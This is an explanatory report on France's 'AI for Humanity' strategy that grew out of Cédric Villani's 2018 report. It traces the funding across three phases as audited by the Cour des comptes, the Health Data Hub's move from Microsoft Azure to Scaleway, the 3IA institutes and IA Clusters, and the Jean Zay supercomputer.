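# The Villani Report and France's "AI for Humanity" Strategy: Proposals, Money and Results

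## The mission, its report and the money that followed

The French mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered the Villani report, a study of artificial intelligence policy titled *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, to the government in March 2018. President Emmanuel Macron immediately used it to launch a national AI strategy, "AI for Humanity", with about €1.5 billion of state money through 2022. The first phase mainly funded research. A second phase, from 2023 to 2025, aimed to spread AI through the economy, and the government announced a third in February 2025.

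Tracing where the money went is harder than it should be. The fullest account is *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, which had already examined the research part of the strategy in April 2023.

### The mission

Villani won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010, and entered the National Assembly in June 2017 as a deputy for Essonne, south of Paris, in Macron's party. AI was not his field. In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of the report, Villani (2018) admits that he "deeply underestimated" AI as a young mathematician in the 1990s. He was later somewhat surprised to see AI papers cite his work on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move things from one arrangement to another.

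Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the work as a parliamentary mission, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani's foreword mentions a full-time team of seven, but the title page lists six names. Marc Schoenauer was a senior researcher at Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. The other four (Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin) came from the Conseil national du numérique, a council that advises the government on digital policy. Villani also relied on AI specialists outside the team, especially Yann Ollivier, a former research associate.

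The team could draw on earlier reports, including *France IA*, begun under Axelle Lemaire, and one by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot for parliament's office for the evaluation of science and technology. The data protection authority, the CNIL, had written about the ethics of algorithms, and the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an advisory body on employment, had written about jobs. France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the prime minister, also contributed. The mission held hearings with hundreds of experts, and thousands of people took part in an online consultation set up by the non-profit Parlement & Citoyens. The team made short visits to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, Regensburg, London, Zürich, Bologna, Lisbon, Tel Aviv and Haifa. Two science fiction authors let the team print their stories in the report.

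### The diagnosis and the six parts

Much of the diagnosis concerns power. Villani writes that the United States and China lead the field, with investments far beyond Europe's, while Canada, the United Kingdom and above all Israel hold key positions. In his view, France and Europe are already "cybercolonies" in many respects, a term he credits to a 2013 report by Catherine Morin-Desailly whose title asked whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. He cites the education ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the internal security service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. European firms, convinced that they had already lost, were giving in to the American giants, and every week private companies, many of them foreign, were hiring researchers away from the state's laboratories.

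Villani concludes that market forces cannot guarantee political independence and that the state has to step in. Its first task, in his view, is to get data shared more widely, since a handful of very large companies hold most of the useful data. He doubts that a "European Google" is the way to catch up and wants Europe to have its own model. The French title reflects this programme through the word *sens*, which means both "direction" and "meaning". In the original edition, Villani (2018) adds a third sense, explaining the technology to the people who live with it.

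The report has six parts:

1. The first is an economic policy built on wider access to data and on four priority sectors: health, ecology, transport and defence.
2. The second is about public research, which Villani wants to strengthen with a network of interdisciplinary institutes, more computing power and better careers.
3. The third deals with work, and with how to foresee the effects of automation and change training in time.
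4. The fourth joins AI to ecology, both as a tool for the environment and as a consumer of energy.
5. The fifth is on ethics, from opening the "black box" of algorithms to police and military uses.
6. The sixth is on inclusion, chiefly the shortage of women in digital professions and access to public services.

The French edition closes with five separate studies of education, health, agriculture, transport and defence.

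### The announcement of 29 March 2018

Villani handed the report to the prime minister on 28 March 2018, according to a 2026 report of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Macron announced the strategy the next day at a public event of speeches and debates, which Cassard (2019) describes in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, published in the newsletter of the Collège de France.

Macron presented four themes, listed by the Cour des comptes as AI research and higher education, the opening of data, support for the priority sectors that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. These follow the Villani report fairly closely, though ecology and inclusion, which each had a full part of the report, did not get their own themes. But the auditors found that the first phase concentrated on research and left out most of what the other three themes covered. In 2025 they judged that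 about a third of Villani's recommendations still largely remained to be carried out.

Little of the €1.5 billion can have been new money, since according to the auditors it came essentially from existing sources. Ministries redirected part of their budgets, and the government drew on an innovation fund for industry, a fund for modernising public administration, a national skills plan and two earlier state investment programmes.

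The announcement is open to two criticisms. The sum was small, around €300 million a year in a field where Villani had just described the leaders as far ahead in spending, and much of it was existing money under a new label. Using existing money could be defended on the grounds that it let the government announce and start the strategy without first creating new schemes. This defence is only partly convincing, because although the public supercomputer Jean Zay entered service in 2019, the 3IA institutes, the interdisciplinary research institutes that were the report's flagship proposal, got going only in 2021. The auditors also found that money taken from existing schemes was not guaranteed to last and made the budget complex and difficult to follow.

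Critics still raise the strategy's size. Valentin (2026), in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from a right-wing deputy to the minister for AI, compares French ambitions with the $285.9 billion that American private investors put into AI in 2025. The comparison is lopsided because it sets private capital against a state programme. The strategy was also never the whole of French public spending on AI. The national research agency had funded 720 AI projects outside it since 2018, for €340 million, and by the end of 2024 the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI across all of France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that Macron announced in October 2021. The Cour des comptes does not accept that this €3.4 billion amounts to an overall AI policy. On scale, it is more telling that the state fell short of its own plans.

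### The first phase, line by line

The French state *programmes* money by setting it aside in a plan, then *commits* it by legally promising it to a recipient, and finally *pays* it. The auditors compared the amounts programmed and committed for 2018–2022. Their figures are below, in millions of euros.

| Part of the strategy | Programmed | Share | Committed | Share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
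| Research | 445 | 29% | 588 | 46% | +143 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 27% | 366 | 29% | −44 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 10% | 204 | 16% | +50 |
| Economy | 390 | 26% | 114 | 9% | −276 |
| Higher education (below doctoral level) | 128 | 8% | 0 | 0% | −128 |
| Total | 1,527 | 100% | 1,272 | 100% | −255 |

The shares follow from the amounts. (The auditors print 27% for defence in the committed column, but 366 out of 1,272 is 29%.)

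Overall, the state committed 17% less than it had planned, although research received about a third more than planned. The economic part, which paid for innovation challenges and projects with companies, lost 71% of its budget, and the state spent none of the money for higher education. Ethics, one of Macron's four themes, never had a budget line.

Including defence somewhat distorts the breakdown of spending, because the armed forces ministry ran that part by itself and never really connected it to the rest of the strategy. Without defence, the total was €906 million, of which 65% went to research. Most of the rest went to public administration, including about €80 million for the Health Data Hub, a platform for access to health records.

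The Cour des comptes calls these figures approximations, limited by the available data. The administrations in charge of the budget had kept no complete and rigorous record of what the state programmed, committed and spent. When the auditors asked for one in 2025, officials had "the greatest difficulty" in putting together consistent figures. The worst problem was general-purpose funding. If a fund for modernising public services pays for a project that uses some machine learning, someone has to decide how much of the grant counts as AI. Different answers produce different totals, so the amounts that governments quoted changed from one announcement to the next. A shift of €44 million in defence or €50 million in public administration could partly reflect such choices. They cannot account for the collapse of the economic part, which is too large, or for the zero for higher education, where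 there was no spending to apportion.

Private funding for the first phase is even harder to determine than public funding. Governments also published changing figures for companies' contributions, without a sound method for calculating them, and the auditors could not establish a reliable amount.

In April 2023 they recommended a single budget document that would let anyone follow the policy and measure its effects. Two and a half years later they judged that the government had only partly done this.

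### The second phase: €1.5 billion announced, €289 million paid

The government announced the second phase in November 2021 with a budget of €2.1 billion, €1.5 billion of it from the state. This time all the state money came from one place, France 2030, which made the accounts easier to follow. They show a steep drop at each stage:

| State money, second phase | € million | Share of the €1.5 billion |
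|---|---|---|
| Announced, November 2021 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Programmed in the end | 1,055 | 70% |
| Committed by 30 June 2025 | 830 | 55% |
| Paid by 30 June 2025 | 289 | 19% |

Part of the first drop came from budget cuts in 2023, when the government moved money around within France 2030. The plan also did not account for generative AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials had to stop some schemes and trim others to find money for language models, a technology in which France was then almost completely dependent on others, according to the Cour des comptes. Payments were low because most schemes started one to three years after ministers first announced them.

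The split of the €1,055 million is odd for a phase meant mainly to spread AI through the economy. Research and higher education received €688 million, or 65%. Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI received €221 million, and generative AI €136 million. Direct help for companies to adopt AI received €10 million, about 1%. In answers to the Sénat in April 2026, the ministry for AI acknowledged that AI was spreading too slowly in the economy and said that two thirds of the earlier phases' money had gone to research and higher education. By the auditors' figures, that share is right for the second phase but too high for the first, when research received 46%.

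The usual total for both phases also needs correcting. Senators put it at €2.4 billion, and the French government's February 2025 dossier, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle*, gives more than €2.5 billion since 2018. The senators added €1.3 billion in commitments for the first phase to €1.1 billion that was only programmed for the second, with both figures rounded up. Commitments alone came to €2.1 billion across the two phases by June 2025.

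### Who was in charge

More than twenty bodies were directly involved in the first phase, and nobody had clearly defined all their roles. Inria coordinated research from June 2019. The armed forces ministry handled defence, the state's digital directorate handled public administration, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises handled industry. A secretariat under the prime minister oversaw the investment funds, while the national research agency and the public investment bank Bpifrance distributed much of the money.

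A national coordinator oversaw all of them, with a staff of essentially one deputy. Villani had recommended a coordinator across ministries, and the first took up the post in the prime minister's digital service in February 2018, a month before the report came out. That coordinator's term ended in November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the economy ministry, reasoning that industry and the spread of AI now mattered most. Renaud Vedel took over on 9 March, according to the trade publication ActuIA. The move brought the coordinator closer to companies but further from the prime minister's office, the only one with authority over every ministry.

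The auditors found that officials had gradually stopped collecting the indicators they used to track the first phase and did not replace them until 2024. The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first, and the third without thoroughly evaluating either. Decisions were also slow. Under France 2030, any investment above €15 million needs approval from a committee of senior directors and then from the prime minister, which takes several months. The second phase's largest scheme, the nine university centres called IA Clusters, received its first commitment of funds three years after the announcement.

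Many of the people the auditors consulted regard the network of researchers, founders, companies and investors that successive coordinators helped to build as one of the strategy's main achievements. That is plausible but almost impossible to measure. The network also depends heavily on individuals. When the people who ran two large innovation challenges in the first phase left, the challenges lost momentum and proper records of the money were lost.

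In November 2025 the Cour des comptes recommended replacing the coordinator with a general secretariat for AI by the end of that year. The secretariat would be attached to the prime minister and have a real team and budget. The coordinator's post was already vacant. Guillaume Avrin had left it in July 2025 and, as ActuIA reported, joined the company Arlequin AI. A successor arrived only in March 2026, so the post was empty while the third phase was getting under way. The Sénat found it surprising that a declared national priority had gone eight months without anyone to steer it.

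### The third phase

Ministers announced the third phase on 6 February 2025, days before the international AI summit in Paris. Its four priorities are computing infrastructure and other critical links in the supply chain, training and attracting talent, faster use of AI, and trustworthy AI. The government released the details in stages over the following months, at the summit, at two trade and investment events and in "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), a July plan for companies. The plan aims for all large French groups, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of very small ones to be using AI by 2030. The government put the starting figure for small and medium-sized firms at 13%. To reach these targets, it proposed 300 "AI ambassadors", subsidised consultancy, state-guaranteed loans and an online training academy.

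The most novel scheme is "Pionniers de l'IA" ("AI pioneers"), with €100 million planned for joint public and private projects that might transform a whole industry. Its model is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Cour des comptes also lists €100 million for French cloud providers, €70 million for computing capacity, €40 million for research chairs and €25 million for chips and the software that runs on them, which brings the total to €335 million. But the cloud and computing money was already in a separate cloud strategy, and the research chairs were left over from the second phase, when they were never launched. Without these items, the total is €125 million. As in 2018, old money had been announced again, and the auditors judged that the sums announced for the third phase were far below those of the first two.

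Reuters' *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said on 16 June 2026 that the state would invest €655 million in AI. It would also create one chatbot for all state services, another for the public health insurer and a new platform for access to public data. The money is to come from France 2030. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) quotes Lecornu defending it as a way to avoid "new strategic dependencies". The amount addresses the auditors' complaint about size, at least on paper. It is state investment, whereas the €109 billion that Macron announced at the Paris summit consisted of investors' pledges.

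Of the individual schemes, Pionniers de l'IA has made visible progress. It opened for applications in September 2025, and ministers named 28 new winners from its second round in the French government's press release of 18 June, *France 2030* (2026). The chatbot for public employees was due by the end of 2026. In July Valentin asked whose servers it would run on, which the government had not disclosed, and whether a tool on foreign infrastructure could count as sovereign. In the same question, Valentin asked what the first two phases had achieved against each target.

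The €655 million is best read as the amount announced rather than the amount spent. In the second phase, ministers promised €1.5 billion, but more than three and a half years later less than a fifth of it had reached recipients.

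## Data sharing and the four priority sectors

Villani put data first, ahead of research institutes and computing power. The data proposals were also a relatively cheap part of the programme, since most concerned laws, contracts and habits rather than subsidies.

Machine-learning systems pick up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, so a company or laboratory without examples cannot build one. Villani notes that software translated French into English much better than into Thai because far fewer texts exist in both French and Thai. Someone also has to label the examples, which is slow and expensive. Villani concedes that small datasets can give good results with the right model, but regards access to data as essential for any French or European AI industry.

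Villani argued that the big platforms had already won the contest for personal data. American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France. He expected the next contest to be over data from particular industries, where Europeans still had a chance. But in a 2017 survey funded by the European Union, about 90% of businesses said they did not share data with other businesses.

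### Getting data to circulate

Villani wanted companies to begin by pooling data voluntarily. Manufacturers of driverless cars, for example, might agree because none of them can foresee every driving situation alone. Each collects its own driving records and needs about a year's worth to cover every kind of weather, and records from Paris are little use in Mumbai. If manufacturers shared some of their scenarios, each could test its cars against a much wider set. After an accident, a manufacturer could also show that its car had passed the best tests available and not just its own.

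The state would act as a trusted third party. It would bring companies together, provide model contracts and, with the CNIL, publish guidance on what they may legally share. Villani cites an American precedent in which airlines give data on domestic flights to a federal statistics bureau, which aggregates it and returns the results for planning. The EU's 2022 Data Governance Act set rules for neutral intermediaries that arrange data exchanges. These can be private companies, so the state is more a regulator than the intermediary Villani proposed.

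His second proposal was compulsory access to some private data "of public interest". One example is data from Linky, the connected electricity meter, which records each household's consumption. Developers could use the readings to help households use less power, and suppliers could use them to make better estimates and smooth out peaks in demand. The data would go either to public authorities alone or to everyone. It would first have to be anonymised, and Villani wanted the cost of this settled in advance.

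Villani rejected a general duty to open private data, largely following a 2015 government report by Laurent Cytermann. No definition of public interest fits every sector, and a blanket rule could infringe the freedom to run a business and discourage companies from collecting data. The most awkward objection, given the policy's purpose, was that the internet giants would be best placed to exploit whatever French companies had to publish. These are good reasons, but going case by case is slow, because each sector needs its own negotiation and often its own law. Parliament passed one for transport in December 2019, requiring operators of public transport and shared vehicles to publish data on their services. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let public bodies demand private data, but only in cases of exceptional need, such as an emergency.

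The proposal on text and data mining went furthest in law. Mining means using software to search large collections of text or data for patterns, which usually requires copying them first. A researcher who had paid to read a publisher's articles still needed separate permission to copy them for mining. France had created a copyright exception for public research in 2016 but never issued the decree to put it into effect. Villani wanted the decree issued at once, and a wider discussion about mining by journalists, associations and businesses. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, which France wrote into its own law in 2021, allows research organisations to mine anything to which they have lawful access, and everyone else to do so unless the rights holder has opted out.

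Villani's most original idea was to let citizens donate their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right to retrieve the personal data they have provided to a service and take it elsewhere. Villani suggested that they could also take it to a public body. Patients could answer a call from a research institute, or a mayor could ask residents for their records from transport apps. This would place no new duty on companies. The Data Governance Act created a legal status for non-profit organisations that collect such donations, which it calls "data altruism". Volunteers are rarely typical of the population, however, so a model trained on their data may work poorly for everyone else.

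### Why these four sectors

Because the budget was limited, Villani wanted the state to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. He used seven criteria, including the likely effect on the economy and the public interest, the presence of capable companies and laboratories, an "initial fuel" such as usable data or a ready market, and whether the technology could spread to other fields. One criterion, the need for a push from the state, best explains the final list. Banking and insurance were also French strengths, but they were already investing on their own and did not want the government involved.

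That criterion keeps the state from paying for what companies would have done anyway. It also makes the policy depend on public administration, which Villani describes as badly organised for AI, with departments that build incompatible systems and fear losing control of their data.

Villani's main tool was a shared platform for each sector. It would gather the sector's data, give researchers, companies and authorities different levels of access, and provide computing power and a place for trials. He also wanted "sandboxes", in which innovators would get temporary relief from some rules, help complying with the others, and resources for field tests. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has run a sandbox since 2021, but it offers legal advice and no exemptions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox.

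Public procurement was the third tool. Villani put it at about €71.5 billion a year and thought too little of it went to new products, partly because officials feared personal liability if a purchase failed. French procurement rules applied from €25,000 and European rules from €144,000 for central government, and he wanted to close the gap. A decree of December 2018 partly did so by letting public buyers purchase innovative products worth less than €100,000 without a competition. He also wanted the state to use legal exceptions to favour European suppliers, and suggested that a repository of citizens' health data could qualify as a vital interest of the state.

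### The Health Data Hub

France built a health data repository with an American supplier. The Health Data Hub, now usually called by its French name, Plateforme des données de santé, is the closest thing to the sector platforms that Villani proposed. Parliament created it by a law of 24 July 2019. According to the Plateforme des données de santé's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it had a budget of €20.6 million and more than 110 staff in 2025, and was supporting 233 research projects, 59 of them with companies.

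A team that wants to use the main national health database, which contains health insurance reimbursement records, usually goes through three stages. An ethics and scientific committee judges whether the project is in the public interest. The CNIL then checks that it complies with data protection law, unless the project qualifies for one of its simplified procedures. Finally, someone has to extract and prepare the records. The platform has no full copy of the database, so its staff send code to the national health insurer, which runs the extraction. The platform contributed to 283 extractions in 2025, compared with 295 in 2024. The Cour des comptes found that approvals alone can take over six months.

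The missing copy results from a long dispute about hosting. A Health Data Hub presentation (2024), written in November 2019, describes a comparison of hosts on security, performance, cost and speed that was completed in February 2019. The government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud service, without a competitive tender according to Marchandon's Reuters story of April 2026. In April 2020 the government opened the platform early to support research on Covid-19. Three months later the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. Villani had called the agreement full of grey areas and fit only as a stopgap.

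Opponents of the Microsoft contract went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In October 2020 its judge refused to suspend the platform but accepted that American authorities might demand data from Microsoft, and ordered stronger safeguards. The health minister, Olivier Véran, promised to move to a new host within two years (18 months, according to a later written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament), but the move did not happen. In January 2022, according to another question in the Assemblée nationale, the platform withdrew its request to the CNIL to host a copy of the national database. Its director, Stéphanie Combes, then said that a move did not seem possible before 2025.

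On 21 December 2023, the CNIL authorised Microsoft hosting for a single project, EMC2, for three years. The deputy who asked about Véran's promise wrongly took this to cover the health insurance data in general.

Parliament tightened the rules on sensitive data in the cloud in 2024 with a law known as SREN. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* explains that hosts must ensure nobody can access such data from a country outside the European legal framework. In July 2025 the platform opened a tender for an interim host, and the new environment was due to be running by summer 2026.

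It missed that date too. Early in 2026 the platform turned to replacing Azure completely, and on 23 April the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a French cloud company. It now expected to have its own copy of the national database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. No report of an opening had appeared by early December 2026, so Scaleway does not yet seem to hold the database.

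Six days after the announcement, the new director, Hela Ghariani, told a parliamentary inquiry that eight suppliers had made offers and none met all of the more than 350 technical requirements (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2026). The platform and Scaleway would therefore have to work around the gaps. The system also needs a security audit and the CNIL's approval before the copy can go live. More than 250 projects were still on Azure, and Ghariani planned to keep that service for another 12 to 18 months so that none would have to stop.

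Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub* reported in April that Scaleway was certified to host health data but was still seeking SecNumCloud, the national security agency's stricter qualification. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reported that in August the prime minister made the latest version of SecNumCloud compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds. The timetable therefore probably depends on Scaleway's qualification as well as on the platform's own engineers.

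### Was the wait worth it?

The case for sovereign hosting is mainly legal. An American company has to obey American courts and agencies even when its servers are in Europe, and no contract with a French customer can change that. The database covers tens of millions of people, who cannot change their medical history if someone obtains it. Removing names helps, but a long series of dated treatments can still identify a person. Ghariani also told the inquiry that health is one of the last fields in which European companies have a strong position, and that France should keep that position.

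The Cour des comptes complained that nobody had weighed the benefits of using the data against the actual risks. The benefits are hard to quantify, but researchers use the records to study how well treatments work and which patients suffer side effects, and delay postpones their findings. The platform has gone almost five years, since January 2022, without the copy it was supposed to have. Neither ministers nor their critics offered an estimate of how likely an American demand for the data was, or of how much the delay harmed patients.

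The auditors are right about the method, but that does not mean the state should have stayed with Microsoft. A formal comparison might have supported a temporary copy on Azure with strict limits, as the CNIL accepted for EMC2, while the platform prepared its move. The government would also have learned earlier what French suppliers could do. Ghariani said these suppliers had added important functions since 2023, including better control of access and encryption keys, which suggests that a move in 2022 would have been difficult. But deputies complained that the government never showed parliament its regular market reviews, so outsiders could not check this at the time.

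Hosting also accounts for only part of the delay. Ghariani said that the new system would speed up the extraction of records but leave the ethics committee's and the CNIL's reviews unchanged. A team that waits six months for approval today could therefore wait just as long with Scaleway.

Sovereignty will also remain an issue in Europe. The European Health Data Space, a new system for sharing health data across borders, requires countries to keep the data in the EU, with some exceptions, but does not require hosts to meet standards as strict as France's. Ghariani expects France to refuse to share data with bodies that have lower standards, and lawsuits to follow.

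The platform has meanwhile produced some training data without these problems. It coordinates PARTAGES, a project with research teams, 20 hospitals and the French AI companies Mistral and reciTAL, in which more than 120 doctors wrote and checked over 6,000 medical reports on imaginary patients. Anyone can reuse the reports to build medical language models, since they contain no real person's data. They cannot replace the national database, because researchers cannot learn anything new from them about how real patients respond to treatment.

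Hospitals have also been building their own data warehouses, with €75 million of public money. The Cour des comptes examined the warehouses in November 2026. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the court acknowledged progress but regretted that sovereignty was still incomplete. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé* reported on 2 December that the auditors had endorsed ending the platform's role as the single entry point to the university hospitals' warehouses. If so, health data in France will be less centralised than in Villani's model of one shared platform per sector.

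### Results in the other sectors

No other priority sector got a public platform as prominent as the Health Data Hub. The Cour des comptes found that the first phase did little for the industries most affected by AI, and state funding for them went mostly to competitions and individual projects.

The two largest were "grand challenges". One supported 17 projects on AI for medical diagnosis, with mixed results. The other addressed the need for makers of aircraft, cars and power stations to show that a system is reliable before using it in a critical role. It led to Confiance.ai, a programme in which companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales worked with public researchers on shared methods and software for testing industrial AI. This is one of the better results outside pure research, and it is close to what Villani had wanted from pooling, because competitors worked together on a problem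 that none of them could easily solve alone.

"Challenges IA" was less successful. Large organisations each set a problem, and young companies competed for public money to solve it. The sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. In describing DARPA, the American defence research agency, which funds very risky inventions, Villani had written that success rates as low as 10% were nothing to fear. A sponsor that chooses a problem from its own business should find the answer useful more often. Villani had also recommended that public challenges include a possible purchase from the start, so that the winner could go straight from a trial to a contract.

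In defence, the main product is ARTEMIS.IA, a platform that the armed forces use to process large amounts of data from many sources. The auditors found progress less clear in defence than in research. Outsiders have little evidence for judging it because such systems are largely secret.

The auditors were more positive about energy-saving AI, where they found significant progress. Villani had asked for AI that uses as little energy as possible, years before large language models made electricity use a central concern. In June 2024 the French standards body AFNOR published a guide to measuring and reducing the environmental impact of AI systems. The guide is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether buyers start asking suppliers to follow it. Results were weaker for embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars and sensors rather than in data centres.

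Villani wanted the state to set an example, with a shared centre of about thirty specialists to advise ministries. The auditors instead found 46 isolated projects in public administration. They called the overall result "very disappointing" and concluded that the administration had fallen behind. Even a successful project can have little effect if it is isolated, because the next ministry has to start again with its own data and contracts.

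Companies that might use AI got the least help. Villani had described a typical firm with years of useful data that could neither define what it needed nor find a French supplier, and so went to an international giant. He proposed a one-stop shop to advise such buyers, and a label and awards to make French suppliers easier to find and trust. The second phase had only €10 million for adoption. The number of French AI start-ups doubled between 2021 and 2025 to more than 1,000, but the auditors concluded that the expected surge in AI use across the economy had not happened.

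## Research institutes, pay and computing power

Villani thought France had to compete for researchers as well as data, and American companies were now recruiting French researchers in Paris itself. Facebook had just announced an expansion of its laboratory there, and Google was about to open one. Villani welcomed both as signs of France's appeal but feared that they would draw senior scientists and new graduates away from public research. Universities would then have fewer teachers at a time when master's courses in AI were already turning good students away.

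### A network of institutes

Villani proposed a national network of four to six 3IA institutes. Canada was one of the models. It had only 36 million people but was among the world leaders in AI, and its federal government had just set aside C$125 million (about €80 million) for a strategy built around institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. French expertise was spread across universities, engineering schools and national research bodies, and Villani thought its weakest points were the links between disciplines and between laboratories and industry. Each institute would therefore combine AI with a few other fields, such as biology or law, and work with students and companies from the start.

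Researchers could join an institute in four ways. Fellows would work there full time, with a suitable salary and money for a team of doctoral students and postdocs. Associate fellows would keep their existing post and receive a chair, with extra pay and a budget for a small team. Fellows could co-opt affiliated researchers who worked on related subjects, and visitors could stay for three months to a year. The institutes' researchers would teach only one or two modules a year.

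Companies would pay to take part. Permanent members would pay an annual fee based on their means and could place their own engineers in the institute. Affiliated members would pay less and attend seminars, as companies do at the Technion in Israel. Occasional members would buy a few hours of advice.

Villani gave almost as much weight to administration. Public researchers were spending more and more time on grant applications, and only about 12% of those to the national research agency succeeded. He wanted the state to fund the institutes for at least seven years at a time and to match what companies paid. Researchers would buy equipment by card and have their purchases reviewed afterwards, and an agreement with a company would take about a week to conclude.

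A new researcher with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Villani accepted that the state could never match pay at Google or Facebook, but called for at least doubling starting salaries. He also wanted a supercomputer designed for AI, free for French researchers and their partners on joint projects. It would have thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits them to training neural networks. Most projects needed only a few dozen GPUs, and for these he proposed publicly funded access to a private cloud.

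### Four institutes, three years later

An international jury chose four institutes in April 2019: Prairie in Paris, 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice, MIAI in Grenoble and ANITI in Toulouse. The state signed agreements with them in summer 2020, and they started work in earnest only in 2021.

The institutes had 150 chairs, 8% of them international. The Cour des comptes quotes Inria's estimates that in four years the network and its partners, mostly companies, brought together more than 500 researchers, paid for nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and signed over a hundred partnerships with industry. Many of the 500 researchers were probably not new recruits, because the institutes built on existing teams. The estimates also need some caution because Inria coordinates the programme.

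The most surprising omission was Paris-Saclay, a leading science university with Jean Zay on its campus. Villani had noted that its data science institute, DATAIA, already met nearly all the criteria for a 3IA institute. The auditors blame the selection method, because the jury gave more weight to the proposed projects than to the strength of the institutions behind them, and the slow start meant some projects risked going out of date before work began. But Villani had asked for an independent international jury and a wide geographical spread, and a competition on those terms cannot guarantee any one university a place. The state partly made up for the omission in 2020 with 43 chairs outside the institutes, many of them at Saclay and two other centres in the Paris region.

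Funding lasted four years instead of the seven or more that Villani had wanted, and the auditors thought this too short compared with similar German centres. A doctorate takes at least three years, so an institute with a four-year grant can promise a new researcher little more than one cohort of doctoral students.

### Nine clusters

In the second phase, nine IA Clusters took over. They are the four institutes, three centres in the Paris region that had developed without the 3IA label, and two newcomers.

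| IA Cluster | Universities and schools | State grant (€ million) | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie-PSAI | Paris Sciences et Lettres | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Grenoble Alpes | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! Paris | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, HEC Paris | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Lorraine, Strasbourg | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | 20 | 220% |
| ANITI | Toulouse | 20 | 20% |
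| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Côte d'Azur | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Rennes | 20 | 45% |

The grants total €360 million over five years, an average of €72 million a year. The state had first planned €450 million over seven years, or about €64 million a year. It committed the money only in November 2024, two years after the universities submitted their bids. The universities lost time, and a shortage of time was already the main weakness of the 3IA institutes.

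The state required at least 20% in private funding, and eight of the nine plans exceeded that. The plans include percentages above 100, which make sense only as shares of the state grant. On that reading, companies planned to contribute about €210 million, over 40% of it for Paris-Saclay and Côte d'Azur. Saclay's partners, which include EDF, Safran and Michelin, pledged more than twice its state grant, which suggests that leaving Saclay out in 2019 was a mistake. Some of the money comes from the kind of foreign company that worried Villani. Meta co-funds two of the Paris clusters, and the Chinese company Huawei co-funds the one in Grenoble.

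Most of the public money pays for fixed-term contracts and hourly teaching. A new degree course needs lecturers for decades, and a university can usually provide them only by moving permanent posts from other subjects. The postponed €40 million for research chairs was meant to encourage this by requiring universities to create permanent posts to qualify. The national research agency planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026.

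### Pay, recruitment and rankings

A research law of December 2020 promised new permanent researchers at least twice the minimum wage, up from 1.7 times. This fell short of doubling starting pay, which would have meant 3.4 times the minimum wage. In 2025 the auditors still found that private-sector salaries made it hard to attract people to academic careers. Villani had described the permanent post as one of the last advantages of French research over its competitors, but the clusters' money mostly pays for temporary posts.

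The auditors also found that "Choose France", a scheme to attract foreign researchers, fell short of its ambitions. People in the field blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in. Villani had recommended helping researchers with residence permits, housing, schools and jobs for their partners. This would have cost far less than matching American pay, so the lack of help is harder to excuse than the low salaries. In April 2025 the government announced another scheme, "Choose France for Science", which includes the postponed chairs.

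France still did well in international rankings. It has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world. Stanford University's ranking for research, training and infrastructure placed it fifth in 2021 and third in 2023. In the Global AI Index, it rose from 13th in September 2024 to fifth a year later. The research programme is very unlikely to explain this second rise, because a country's research does not change that much in one year and the clusters had only just begun to receive money. Investment in generative AI or a change in the index's method is a more likely cause.

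In 2023 the auditors judged that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the strategy.

### Jean Zay and Alice Recoque

The Jean Zay supercomputer entered service in 2019 with 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion operations per second. Extensions raised this to 37 by June 2022 and to 126 in 2025. The 2025 extension cost €45 million, and engineers installed it without shutting the machine down.

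Researchers who publish their results can use Jean Zay free of charge, with help from a team of engineers. According to the auditors, this combination inspired the EU's "AI Factories", which offer computing power and support to researchers and companies. The supercomputer's waste heat warms the equivalent of 1,500 homes.

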